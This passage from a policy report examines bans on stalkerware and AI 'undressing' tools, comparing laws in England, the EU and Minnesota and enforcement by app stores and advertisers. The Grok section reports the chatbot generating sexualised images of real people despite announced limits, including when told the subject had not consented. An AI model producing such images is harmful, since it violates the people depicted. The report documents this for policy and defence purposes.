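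The list probably understates the effect of intermediaries, because breaches make the news, while a seller that loses its card payments may shrink for months and close without anyone reporting why. Still, the list is no evidence that intermediaries closed most of the sellers. Breaches are the most visible cause, but they are crimes that expose victims, so no regulator or campaigner could adopt them as a policy. A breach at an undressing site could release the photos customers uploaded and the fake images made from them.

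So the first premise holds only in a weak form. Stalkerware probably has fewer sellers than in 2020 and takes more effort to install, and two of the security companies find it less often. It is uncertain how much of this is due to pressure. Galperin suggests that US regulators made the market less attractive, but also that abusers switched to cheap Bluetooth trackers, which they can hide in a bag or a car. To the extent that trackers explain the decline, abusers are still following their victims with a different tool.

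## Deciding which tools a ban covers

TheTruthSpy is now called PhoneParental, and if a ban covered only apps advertised for spying on a partner, the new name might be enough to escape it. Lawmakers and companies can define a banned tool in three main ways:

- by capability, meaning what the product can do for an ordinary user;
- by design, meaning what its maker built it to do;
- by marketing, meaning how its seller advertises it.

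An investigator can check what a product can do by using it. Its marketing is just as easy to check, but a seller can quickly rewrite a website. Investigators usually have to infer what a product was designed for from its features, unless they obtain the company's internal documents.

The table applies each test to eight products. Capability here means either monitoring someone remotely without a lasting notice or turning a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image.

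| Product | Caught by capability? | Caught by design? | Caught by marketing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family location app with a lasting notice | No | No | No |
| Parental monitor with a hidden icon | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Phone finder | Only if it can run without a notice | No | No |
| Spying app renamed as child safety | Yes | Yes, if its history is known | No |
| Dedicated undressing site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
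| Face-swap app | Yes, unless it blocks sexual images | No | Only if advertised for sexual images |
| Clothes changer | Yes, unless it blocks nudity | No | Only if advertised for undressing |
| General chatbot with weak safeguards | Yes | No | Usually not |

### Monitoring apps

A family location app, which shows relatives where one another's phones are, passes all three tests if it keeps a notice on every phone. An abuser can still insist that his partner install it and leave it on, and she may not be able to refuse safely. A ban can't prevent this without also stopping people who want to share their location.

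A parental monitor with a hidden icon is harder to classify because its seller advertises it to parents, but it also lets one adult secretly read another's messages. Some parents hide the app so that a child won't delete it, though a password could prevent that too. Under a rule against hidden icons, the seller could keep customers who are open about the monitoring but would lose those who need secrecy.

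The same rule would do more damage to a phone finder, because a visible notice would warn a thief. It would also miss a good deal of abuse, since someone who knows his partner's password may be able to use the finder built into her phone without installing anything.

A developer can get past a marketing test by relabeling an app as a child safety tool, but the new label doesn't change the result of a capability test. Vijay and colleagues found that some developers also removed the hidden functions from their Google Play versions. A capability test would rightly clear those versions, though the sellers may still offer the full versions on their own websites.

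Most of the apps an abuser can find for spying are dual-use apps like these. Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues (2018), in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, searched the web and app stores as an abuser might and used machine learning to pick out several hundred apps that could be dangerous. Dozens were overt spyware, but the majority had a legitimate purpose such as child safety or protection against theft. None of the antivirus and anti-spyware tools they tested treated the dual-use apps as a threat.

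The researchers also wrote to customer support for 11 apps, posing as a woman asking whether her husband would notice that she was tracking him. Of the nine that replied, eight assured her that he would not, and one warned her about the law.

The study measured what was available to abusers, which may differ from what they used. But it suggests that a ban based on design or marketing would miss most of the apps abusers could use, while a ban based on capability alone would remove many that have lawful users. The support replies also suggest that a seller's private messages to customers are better evidence of its purpose than its website, since they may include things the seller would never advertise.

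### Image tools

A dedicated undressing site fails all three tests. Its operator can remove the word "undress" from the landing page, but the free sample, the prices and the prompts would still show what the site is for.

A face-swap app that can put a friend's face on a film poster can also put a real person's face on a pornographic picture the user supplies, because the operation is the same. Shoppers and fashion companies use clothes changers to see how a garment would look on someone, but the operation that replaces a coat with a dress can also replace it with bare skin.

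A marketing test is particularly weak for undressing tools because people other than the seller may advertise them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted some tools with another main purpose because guides to undressing people recommended them. A seller can therefore keep a respectable website and still profit from customers who find the tool through such guides.

What these tools can do depends largely on their filters. A clothes changer that blocks nudity becomes an undressing tool if its operator turns the filter off, with no other change to the product. Regulators should therefore ask how well the safeguards work.

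### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much harm a general-purpose tool with weak safeguards can do. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked it to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted people in swimwear as sexualised and did not establish which images had started as photos of real people, so the number of nonconsensual images was probably lower. If only a tenth were nonconsensual, there would still be about 300,000 of them.

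X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would not edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing for any user. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the person had not agreed. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

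xAI plainly did not build Grok mainly to undress people, so a ban limited to tools designed for that purpose would not have covered it. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had a related problem. It opened an investigation into X but could not investigate xAI, as the law firm JMW explains in *Non-consensual intimate images*.

xAI has since made further changes, at least in one US state. After Minnesota banned undressing tools in August 2026, xAI changed Grok there, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

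Most accounts of how Grok currently behaves come from the two sides of a lawsuit over that ban. xAI says its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The company has also begun to sue users it accuses of getting round those protections. Minnesota alleges in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that products like Grok Imagine generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. Both could be partly right, because a filter that stops most attempts can still let through many images if enough people try.

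### Laws that ban the tool

Most laws against fake nude images apply to the people who make or share them. England and Wales, the European Union and Minnesota have recently also prohibited supplying the tools that make them, but they define those tools quite differently.

| | England and Wales | European Union | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the ban covers | Those that a reasonable person would think someone made or supplied for creating such images | Those intended for it, or that foreseeably do it without adequate safeguards | Those that let users do it without technical skill |
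| What difference consent makes | A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual use | The ban does not cover images made with explicit consent | None |
| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison, a fine, or both | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Applies since 2 December 2026 | On hold since 2 October 2026 |

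#### England and Wales

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence could cover a model file or a site that rents its model to others. According to the solicitor Helen Holder, a purported intimate image is one that appears to be a photograph or film of a person, appears to show an adult, and shows that person in an intimate state.

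Prosecutors have to show that "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider the thing to be for that use, but they don't have to prove what the supplier privately intended. The circumstances could include its features, its advertising and what customers do with it, so the offence combines all three tests. Company directors and managers who agreed to the offence, or knowingly let it happen, are also guilty. UK nationals and UK companies can commit it abroad, which could matter for sites with a British company and a server elsewhere.

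In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers responsible, Hanson and Levitt (2026), wrote that the offence would cover image generators even when people used them with consent. But suppliers have a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent nonconsensual use. A service might therefore be lawful if it checked the identity and consent of everyone in its photos, but a tick-box promise of consent would be unlikely to suffice.

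It is less clear whether the offence covers a general chatbot. A reasonable person might think xAI supplies Grok for answering questions and making all sorts of pictures, but might think differently about a company that knew thousands of customers were using its product to undress people and did nothing.

A separate offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images. In July 2026 the official legislation website still listed the section that creates it, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as not yet in force.

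#### The European Union

The EU added its ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. National governments and the European Parliament both proposed it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

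A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule if the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. A face-swap app or a chatbot can therefore stay on the market if it blocks these images reliably.

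The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. A provider has to anticipate foreseeable attempts to get round them. The safeguards for a system intended for intimate images should include a way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so prosecutors would usually have to use national criminal law against a man who sits at home and makes a fake nude from a colleague's photo.

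The preamble also excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if their intimate parts are not revealed. Many of the pictures that Grok made in January showed women in bikinis, so the ban would probably not cover them.

The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

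#### Minnesota and other US states

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* comes closest to covering tools based only on what they can do. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image with it. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original photo of an identifiable person did not show. The definition applies only if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person in the photo. The maker's purpose and advertising are irrelevant, and there is no exception for consent.

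The law exempts tools that require "technical skill" from the user, which it defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". This probably protects traditional photo editors, because it takes skill to paint a convincing nude by hand. An editor that can produce one from a typed instruction may not qualify. The exemption could also be hard to apply to a model that people run at home, since installing it takes skill but using it afterwards may take very little.

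The state's attorney general can seek a penalty for each violation, and the person shown can sue for up to three times her actual damages. According to TechSpot, xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion in penalties.

xAI sued in late July 2026, days before the law took effect, and argued that the law violates the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment. One of its complaints, which Fortune (2026) describes, is that the definition of "intimate part" covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Minnesota borrowed the definition from its criminal code, where it includes the inner thigh and the breast. xAI argued that harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear could therefore break the law.

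The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that xAI was asking the court to strike down the whole law before anyone had enforced it. To win such a case, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones, and the office argued that xAI had not come close to showing this.

On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law because he found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to sue. He left the free-speech question for later. The attorney general's announcement, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, quotes him as saying that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports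 that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order is therefore little help in predicting whether a capability test can survive in the United States.

Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of undressing services, but MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota's law as the first outright ban.

### Multipurpose tools and lawful uses

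Before the British offence became law, the Revenge Porn Helpline objected to banning only tools "designed exclusively" for nudification. In SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Warns About the Continued Threat of Nudification Apps*, it warned that sellers could claim that undressing people was not a primary feature. A seller might only need to add a background remover to an undressing site to argue that it was a general photo editor. Such a ban would also not have covered a chatbot like Grok.

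The final British law does not contain the word "exclusively", so adding a token extra feature is unlikely to protect a seller. The Helpline's objection is still partly valid for real general-purpose tools, whose makers can argue that undressing people is a misuse of the product. The EU's rule on safeguards addresses these tools more directly.

The objection to the Helpline's position is that a wider ban would also catch lawful editing tools and consensual sexual expression. Minnesota's law carries this risk. An operator would break it by letting an adult performer use an AI tool to make nude images of herself, even though she is the only person shown. A company worried about penalties of $500,000 might also block medical images, art or ordinary swimwear.

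This is a strong argument against banning tools for their capability alone. It is weaker against the EU's approach, which allows general editors that block the prohibited images and allows intimate images if the person shown has agreed. A service could, for example, compare each uploaded photo with a live picture of the customer. That would stop most people from undressing someone else, but customers would have to trust the operator with a scan of their face. None of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined tried to verify consent, so a rule requiring verification would allow some services to operate legally but would not protect those sites from a ban.

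It is harder to decide when safeguards are good enough. Under the regulation's preamble, they must match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Regulators could test safeguards much as Reuters did, by trying a set of prompts on photos of consenting adults. A system that complies with two thirds of the prompts clearly fails. But a popular chatbot that complies only once in 10,000 attempts would still produce 100 fake images in a million attempts, and regulators will have to decide whether that is acceptable.

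Repeated testing suits a regulator examining one large chatbot. It is harder for a company that has to judge thousands of small apps, some of them built to hide what they do from reviewers. Such a company will probably judge apps more by their marketing, which is quick to check, so it will tend to miss the sellers who describe their products most carefully.

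## App stores

Google and Apple face that problem on the largest scale, because most people get their phone apps from Google Play or Apple's App Store. Both companies ban undressing apps, and Google has had detailed rules on monitoring apps since 2020. They also have more power over sellers than most intermediaries do, because they can reject an app, remove one already listed, cut it off from the store's payment system and close the developer's account.

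### Google's rules for monitoring apps

In September 2020 Google announced that it would ban stalkerware from Google Play from 1 October. Other apps that tracked people could stay on four conditions, which Gibson and colleagues reproduce in their 2022 study of how stalkerware makes money:

- The app could not present itself as a tool for spying or secret surveillance.
- It could not hide or disguise its tracking, or mislead people about it.
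- It had to show a notification the whole time it was running, and a unique icon that clearly identified it.
- Neither the app nor its store page could help anyone reach forbidden functions, for example by linking to another version hosted outside the store.

The first condition concerns how the app is marketed, and the second and third mainly concern what it does. Without the fourth, a seller could list a harmless app in the store and use it to send customers to the real product.

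An app that lost its listing would also lose access to Google's in-app billing service, which works only for apps in the store.

### Whether the rules worked

Gibson and colleagues tested the effect on billing using 6,432 Android apps that members of the Coalition Against Stalkerware had identified as stalkerware. They turned each app back into readable source code and searched it for signs of payment methods, including the code that connects an app to Google's billing service. They used the day someone first submitted an app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, as a proxy for its release date. They compared apps first seen in the year before the new rules with those first seen in the year after.

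| Group | Apps | Share containing Google's billing code |
|---|---|---|
| First seen before the change and still in the store | 59 | 83% |
| Other apps first seen before the change | 112 | 57% |
| First seen after the change and not in the store | 300 | 15% |

The fall from 57 to 15 percent suggests that the rules cut many sellers off from Google's billing. But the researchers excluded apps in the store from the later group, and the billing code works only in the store. An app that had only ever been on its maker's website would have had little reason to contain the code, regardless of Google's rules.

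By a rough correction using the study's own numbers, the use of Google's billing code fell by about half, which is still a large drop but smaller than the headline figures suggest. The researchers used 471 of their 584 apps from the two years. Nearly all of the other 113 must have been apps in the store that were first seen after the change, since the three groups cover every other combination. If 83 percent of those apps contained the billing code, the share for all apps first seen after the change would be about a third, compared with 66 percent for the two earlier groups together.

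The dates add more uncertainty, because an app may reach VirusTotal long after its release. The researchers removed eight apps whose version numbers suggested they were older than their dates indicated, but may have missed others. The 584 apps were versions of only 145 products, so a few sellers that released many versions could have shifted the percentages.

The study also has more direct evidence of how well Google enforced the rules. In August 2021, ten months after they took effect, the researchers found 145 apps from the collection still in the store, and 129 remained at the end of October. They chose 16 whose store descriptions mentioned tracking or hidden icons and examined them on a simulated phone and a real one. Twelve did not show the required notice. Another showed an icon only briefly while it was sending location data. One could disguise itself as a calculator, a calendar or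 a note-taking app. The app from pcTattletale, the company that closed after a breach in 2024, only guided the user to a download outside the store, which the fourth condition prohibited.

The researchers picked apps that already looked suspicious, so the failure rate among all 145 was probably lower. Still, Google could have found these violations by running the apps. Nine of the 16 were completely free and carried no advertisements, so losing Google's billing service would have cost their makers nothing.

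### Sideloading

Stalkerware sellers could leave Google Play and stay in business because Android allows sideloading, which means installing an app from outside the official store. The abuser buys a subscription on the seller's website, downloads the app to the victim's phone and changes a setting to allow the installation. The app can then do everything the store prohibits. pcTattletale's website had instructions for removing the notification and the icon.

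The AV-Comparatives test showed that this is only a small obstacle. So *r*, the fraction of customers who find another way to the seller, is probably high for determined abusers and lower for people who would have installed a spying app only because they saw it in the store.

Customers of undressing apps have an even easier substitute, because they can use a website without installing anything. An undressing service removed from the app stores should therefore lose fewer of its determined customers than a stalkerware company did. But an unfamiliar website lacks some advantages of an app store, such as a trusted way to pay and the impression that Apple or Google has checked the product. These advantages probably matter most to casual users and teenagers.

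### Undressing apps in early 2026

In January 2026, critics asked why Apple and Google still offered X and Grok after Grok had produced undressed images of people on X. The Tech Transparency Project, a US research group, checked whether the stores offered other undressing apps. Its researchers searched the stores for common undressing terms, added apps from a list the broadcaster CNBC had shared, and tested the apps on AI-generated photos of fictional women.

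The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store. There were 64 different apps in total, because 38 were in both stores. The researchers used only free features, and they counted some apps based on the paid templates shown. They also counted apps that would put a woman in a bikini, so some of the 64 may not have been able to make a nude image.

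Google's policy already banned apps that "claim to undress people", but many of these apps instead called themselves video generators, face-swap apps or tools for trying on clothes. Apple and Google both asked for the list. Apple then said it had removed 28 apps and warned other developers that they risked removal, and Google removed 31.

Some developers improved their apps instead, which counts of removed apps don't show. The Polish maker of a clothes-changing app with more than 10 million downloads released an Android version with stronger filters before the Project published its findings. When the researchers retested two other apps for their next report, neither produced the nude images it had made in January, though both could put a woman in a bikini.

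The next report, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, came out in April. The researchers entered seven search terms on an iPhone and an Android phone, using new accounts, and tested the first ten apps each search returned. Of the apps tested, 18 of 46 in the App Store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could show a woman nude or in minimal clothing.

The stores also promoted some of these apps. In three of the seven App Store searches, the first result was an advertisement for one, and both stores' autocomplete suggestions led to more of them. After the researchers and Bloomberg News shared their findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Apple declined to comment. Google said it was still investigating, according to 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*.

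One of the App Store apps, which used Grok to make its images, produced a topless picture, although Grok's own app blocked the researchers' requests. The developer said he hadn't known Grok could make such pictures and that he had since tightened the settings. A store therefore can't assume an app is safe just because the supplier of its AI model blocks such requests in its own app.

### Apps that don't advertise undressing

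The Project looked mainly for apps that appeared in searches for undressing. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, examined a whole category of ordinary apps, those that swap faces. They collected 420 apps by searching both stores, and tested the 155 that worked and let users supply both the face and the picture to put it on. In each app they tried to put the face of a clothed person onto a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures of a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin.

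| Result | App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude face swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) |
| Blocked some of them | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) |

Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no such specific rule. The researchers suggest this may explain the difference between the stores. If so, Google's rule helped, but most of the face-swap apps in its store still lacked a working filter.

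None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned undressing. The researchers also found no significant link between an app's safety and its popularity, its advertised uses or the prohibitions in its terms of service. A reviewer who reads only the apps' documents would therefore have little chance of picking out the unsafe apps. Testing each app with a single picture isn't enough either, because half of the 16 partly safe apps failed only on pictures of people with dark skin.

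In the test, the user had to provide the nude body, so these apps are less convenient than a dedicated undressing tool. The study also doesn't show how many customers use them this way. But it does show that the stores could keep removing openly advertised undressing apps without affecting most of the apps that can do something similar.

### What disappeared from search by June

In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched Apple's and Google's app stores for terms that sellers commonly use to promote undressing apps, and found many such apps. It repeated the searches in June and found none. It concluded that Apple and Google had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing, but warned that general image editors were harder to find with keywords.

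We can't tell from the empty results how many apps the stores had removed, because a store can also block a search term and leave the apps in place. When the Project next investigated, in October, both stores were blocking four of its search terms, and Apple was blocking a fifth. The researchers still found plenty of apps with the remaining terms. But blocking a term may deter someone who would give up after one obvious search.

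### The test with teenage accounts

For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), researchers created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy in the United States. One account in each pair had parental controls, which limited it to apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds and required a parent account to approve downloads. The researchers entered 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps from each search, again with AI-generated photos of women.

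Across the four accounts, they found 135 apps that could undress women or put them in pornographic videos. They could download dozens of these apps on each account, with or without parental controls. The main weakness was the age ratings, which depend on what developers say about their own apps. If a developer describes an undressing app as an ordinary photo editor, the controls may let it through, and a parent who has to approve the download sees the same misleading rating. Google had said in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, set the ratings on Google Play.

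Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms. Apple changed its rules three days after the researchers contacted it. The new text explicitly bans apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and tightens the rule against hidden features. Apple also said it removes developers who add undressing functions after review. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), Jenna Sherman of the campaign group UltraViolet Action points out that Apple's policies already prohibited such apps. The new rule may still help reviewers, who previously had to rely on broad bans on "creepy" or pornographic content.

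### What the download and revenue figures measure

Each of the Project's reports gives total downloads and revenue for the apps it found, using estimates from the analytics company AppMagic. The October totals are far higher than the earlier ones.

| Report | How the researchers found the apps | Different apps | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches for undressing terms, plus CNBC's list | 64 | 705 million | $117 million |
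| April | First ten results for seven terms | 38 at most | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | First 15 results for 14 terms | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

Revenue in the October report is 32 times the April figure, but the trade can't have grown that much in six months. Half of the October search terms were new, and some of these were for ordinary photo and video editors, so the October figure probably includes some very popular general apps.

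The estimates of $3.9 billion in revenue and 5.5 billion downloads cover all uses of these apps, including ordinary video editing. Someone who installed ten of the apps accounts for ten downloads. The share of revenue that came from undressing people is unknown because outsiders can't see what customers do inside an app. One percent would be $39 million, and 10 percent would be $390 million.

Apple and Google also did not earn the full $3.9 billion, although Sherman presents the figure as their earnings. They take up to 30 percent of purchases made inside apps, so if the figure is what customers paid, their share would be at most about $1.2 billion. That amount is a poor measure of abuse, but it gives some idea of how much the stores could lose by removing every app on the list. They would lose much less by making the developers add filters.

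### The disguised apps

In November the magazine *Wired* reported on a network of apps that hid their undressing functions. AI Forensics, a non-profit research organisation, had studied an app on Google Play that offered new hairstyles and outfits. People who installed it from its ordinary store page got those features, but people who came through certain advertisements on Meta's platforms could get a different interface, loaded from a website, that made sexual images. A server decided which version each user saw. According to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026), other apps in the network posed as language tutors, workout coaches or editors for pet photos.

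The researchers linked 444 app records through the settings of related websites, but these apps were not all available at once. On 11 September 2026, they found 27 of them on Google Play and 21 in the App Store, a total of 48 listings, equal to about a ninth of the records (林, 2026, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*). The network's reach in the stores at any one time was therefore much smaller than headlines about "over 400" apps suggested, though its operators had many apps to fall back on if a store removed some.

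Apple told *Wired* that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had later replaced the content of the websites the apps loaded. Apple removed 19 apps after receiving the web domains involved. Google had removed most of those in its store before the magazine asked about them, and did not comment. Google seems to have found many of them without a journalist's list, which neither company had clearly done with the apps in the earlier reports.

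### What the stores could do

Reviewing apps before listing them works best against apps that are open about what they do. Apple and Google could also require any app that edits pictures of people to pass a test like the one Daffalla and colleagues used. The test would take four attempts per app, or 620 for all 155 apps in their study, which is little work for companies of their size. Many developers would probably add a filter to keep their listing, as the Polish company did. But a review can't detect a function that the developer switches on afterwards.

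Daffalla and colleagues therefore recommend that the stores keep testing a sample of apps after listing them. Suppose a store tests a random tenth of its image apps each month and catches 80 percent of the tested apps that can undress people. Such an app would have an 8 percent chance of being caught each month and a 63 percent chance over a year. If it showed testers its harmless version nine times out of ten, the chance over a year would be only 9 percent. So testers need to reach apps as customers do, through advertisements as well as the store page.

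The tests may also be legally risky, because the testers would have to use nude pictures. Daffalla and colleagues suggest using AI-generated pictures that don't show a real person, and ask lawmakers to protect people who run such tests in good faith.

One advantage of banning developers over prosecuting them is that a store can ban them wherever they live. Only three of the 70 Android face-swap apps in the study came from developers in the United States. A ban is a serious threat to a company with a popular editing app, which could lose its whole business over a function that few of its customers want. It is much less of a threat to an operator with dozens of disguised apps under different names. To hurt that operator, the store would have to find the connected accounts and close them together. AI Forensics traced some of these connections from outside the stores, and Apple and Google can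 also see developers' payment details and account records.

In the October test, apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on the teenagers' phones. Removal stops new customers but lets existing ones continue, so it would reduce abuse only gradually. Disabling installed copies would work faster. That would be reasonable for an app that only undresses people, but disabling a general photo editor would punish many innocent customers. The store could instead give the editor's developer a deadline to add a working filter against undressing. Most of the face-swap apps that disclosed where they processed faces used a remote server, so many developers could probably add the filter there without waiting for customers to update the app.

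An app store could end the surveillance by disabling installed stalkerware, but this could provoke the abuser, just as removal by security software can. The store would need to work out with domestic-violence organisations how to warn victims beforehand.

Apple and Google have the technical means to do most of this, but they have often acted only after someone else found the apps. San Francisco has sent both companies letters demanding that they remove undressing apps, which gives them another reason to look for themselves. Even thorough enforcement would leave the undressing websites up. Its main benefit would probably be to keep the tools away from people who wouldn't look for a website, including many children.

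## Advertising and affiliate programmes

People who wouldn't look for these tools may still come across them because sellers pay to promote them. Some sellers buy advertisements from companies such as Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Some also pay outsiders commission through affiliate programmes.

### Google's ban on stalkerware advertising

In July 2020 Google announced that it would ban advertisements for products "marketed or targeted with the express purpose of tracking or monitoring another person" without authorization. The ban took effect worldwide on 11 August. Google's *Update to Enabling Dishonest Behavior policy (August 2020)* (2020) gives examples such as spyware for reading a partner's texts, GPS trackers sold for secretly following someone, and cameras marketed for spying. It exempts private investigators and products that parents use to monitor underage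 children. Google promised advertisers at least seven days' warning before suspending an account.

Google's ban on stalkerware advertising addressed a weakness in rules that cover only an app store. CyberScoop pointed out that developers could still buy advertisements that led people to a download elsewhere. But the ban depended on how an app was marketed, and Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware advertising ban by Google a welcome, if incomplete, step* (2020) warned that sellers could get round it by calling their apps parental monitors.

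Slashdot's *'Stalkerware' Phone Spying Apps Have Escaped Google's Ad Ban* quotes the news site TechCrunch, which found seven known stalkerware companies still advertising in Google's search results soon after the deadline. Google removed one company's advertisements and said that enforcement was not always immediate. According to TechRadar, TechCrunch found five app makers still advertising in October 2021, and Google again removed the advertisements it judged to have broken its policy. Avast's *Google Pulls “Stalkerware” Ads* (2021) explains that some got through because the advertisement was mild but led to a page that promoted spying on a partner.

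The mobile security company Certo made the most detailed check in May 2022. It searched Google for ways to track a wife or girlfriend and found advertisements that openly offered this. Using a search analytics tool, it also found that companies that wrote about worried parents on their websites had paid to appear beside searches about spying on partners. MIT Technology Review confirmed the findings in *Google is failing to enforce its own ban on ads for stalkerware* (2022) and reported the advertisements to Google, which removed some but not all of them. Gizmodo's *Google Search Ads Keep Promoting Stalkerware, Despite an Explicit Ban* describes a further search that still turned up several.

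Nobody seems to have counted these advertisements before the ban, so we can't tell how many it prevented. The checks do show that nearly two years after the ban, an abuser could still make an obvious search and find a seller through an advertisement. The ban also hindered anti-spyware companies, because Google's filters blocked advertisements in which they used the word "stalkerware".

Google could have avoided much of the difficulty of judging a seller's purpose by refusing to show ads for any monitoring product beside searches about a partner. It knows what each user has searched for, and a company that really sells to parents would lose little business.

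### Undressing advertisements on Meta's platforms

Most evidence on advertising for undressing tools comes from Facebook and Instagram, partly because Meta has a public, searchable library of advertisements. Other platforms may have a similar problem that is harder to see.

Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for undressing tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. At least 9,156 of them, for 11 tools, ran between 10 September and early December. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for one tool, posted between April and July 2025 and available to users in the UK. Pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures placed such advertisements. Meta removed some of them, but others appear to have run for months.

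Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* describes several measures against the trade that the company announced in June 2025. Some advertisers had used harmless pictures to avoid its nudity filter, so Meta built a detector that finds advertisements for undressing tools even when they contain no nudity. It also expanded the list of words and emojis that its systems look for, and used matching software to find copies of advertisements it had already caught. Its investigators had disrupted four networks of accounts since the start of the year.

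In late March, Meta began sharing the web addresses of undressing tools with other technology companies through an industry programme called Lantern. By June it had shared more than 3,800. The list could alert companies to sites they hadn't heard of, but it needs constant updating because, as Meta noted, operators quickly replace blocked domains.

### The suit against CrushAI's maker

Meta also sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong, identifying it as the company behind the CrushAI undressing apps. According to ABC 17 News, Meta alleged that the company had used at least 170 business accounts to buy advertisements, and that more than 55 users managed over 135 Facebook pages to display them. According to the complaint, over 87,000 advertisements had broken Meta's rules by February 2025.

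Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that Meta asked the court to bar the company from advertising on Meta's platforms and to award $289,200 for the cost of investigating and removing the advertisements. That is about $3.30 per advertisement, probably a small addition to what the company had paid to run them. Even if Meta won everything it asked for, the company would not have to stop selling the tool.

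No judgment or settlement appears to have been reported. A representative of the app told Bellingcat that it had shut down permanently. If so, the suit may have contributed. But the app had operated under several names, and its owners could return under another.

### Counts after Meta's measures

The advertisements continued. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* that many came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. The Tech Transparency Project traced all the ads it counted to one advertising agency, according to The News International's *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (2026). In a letter to Meta, the Office of US Senator Wyden (2026) cited a much larger count by AI Forensics, the group that studied the disguised apps.

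| What the researchers counted | Period | Advertisements | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
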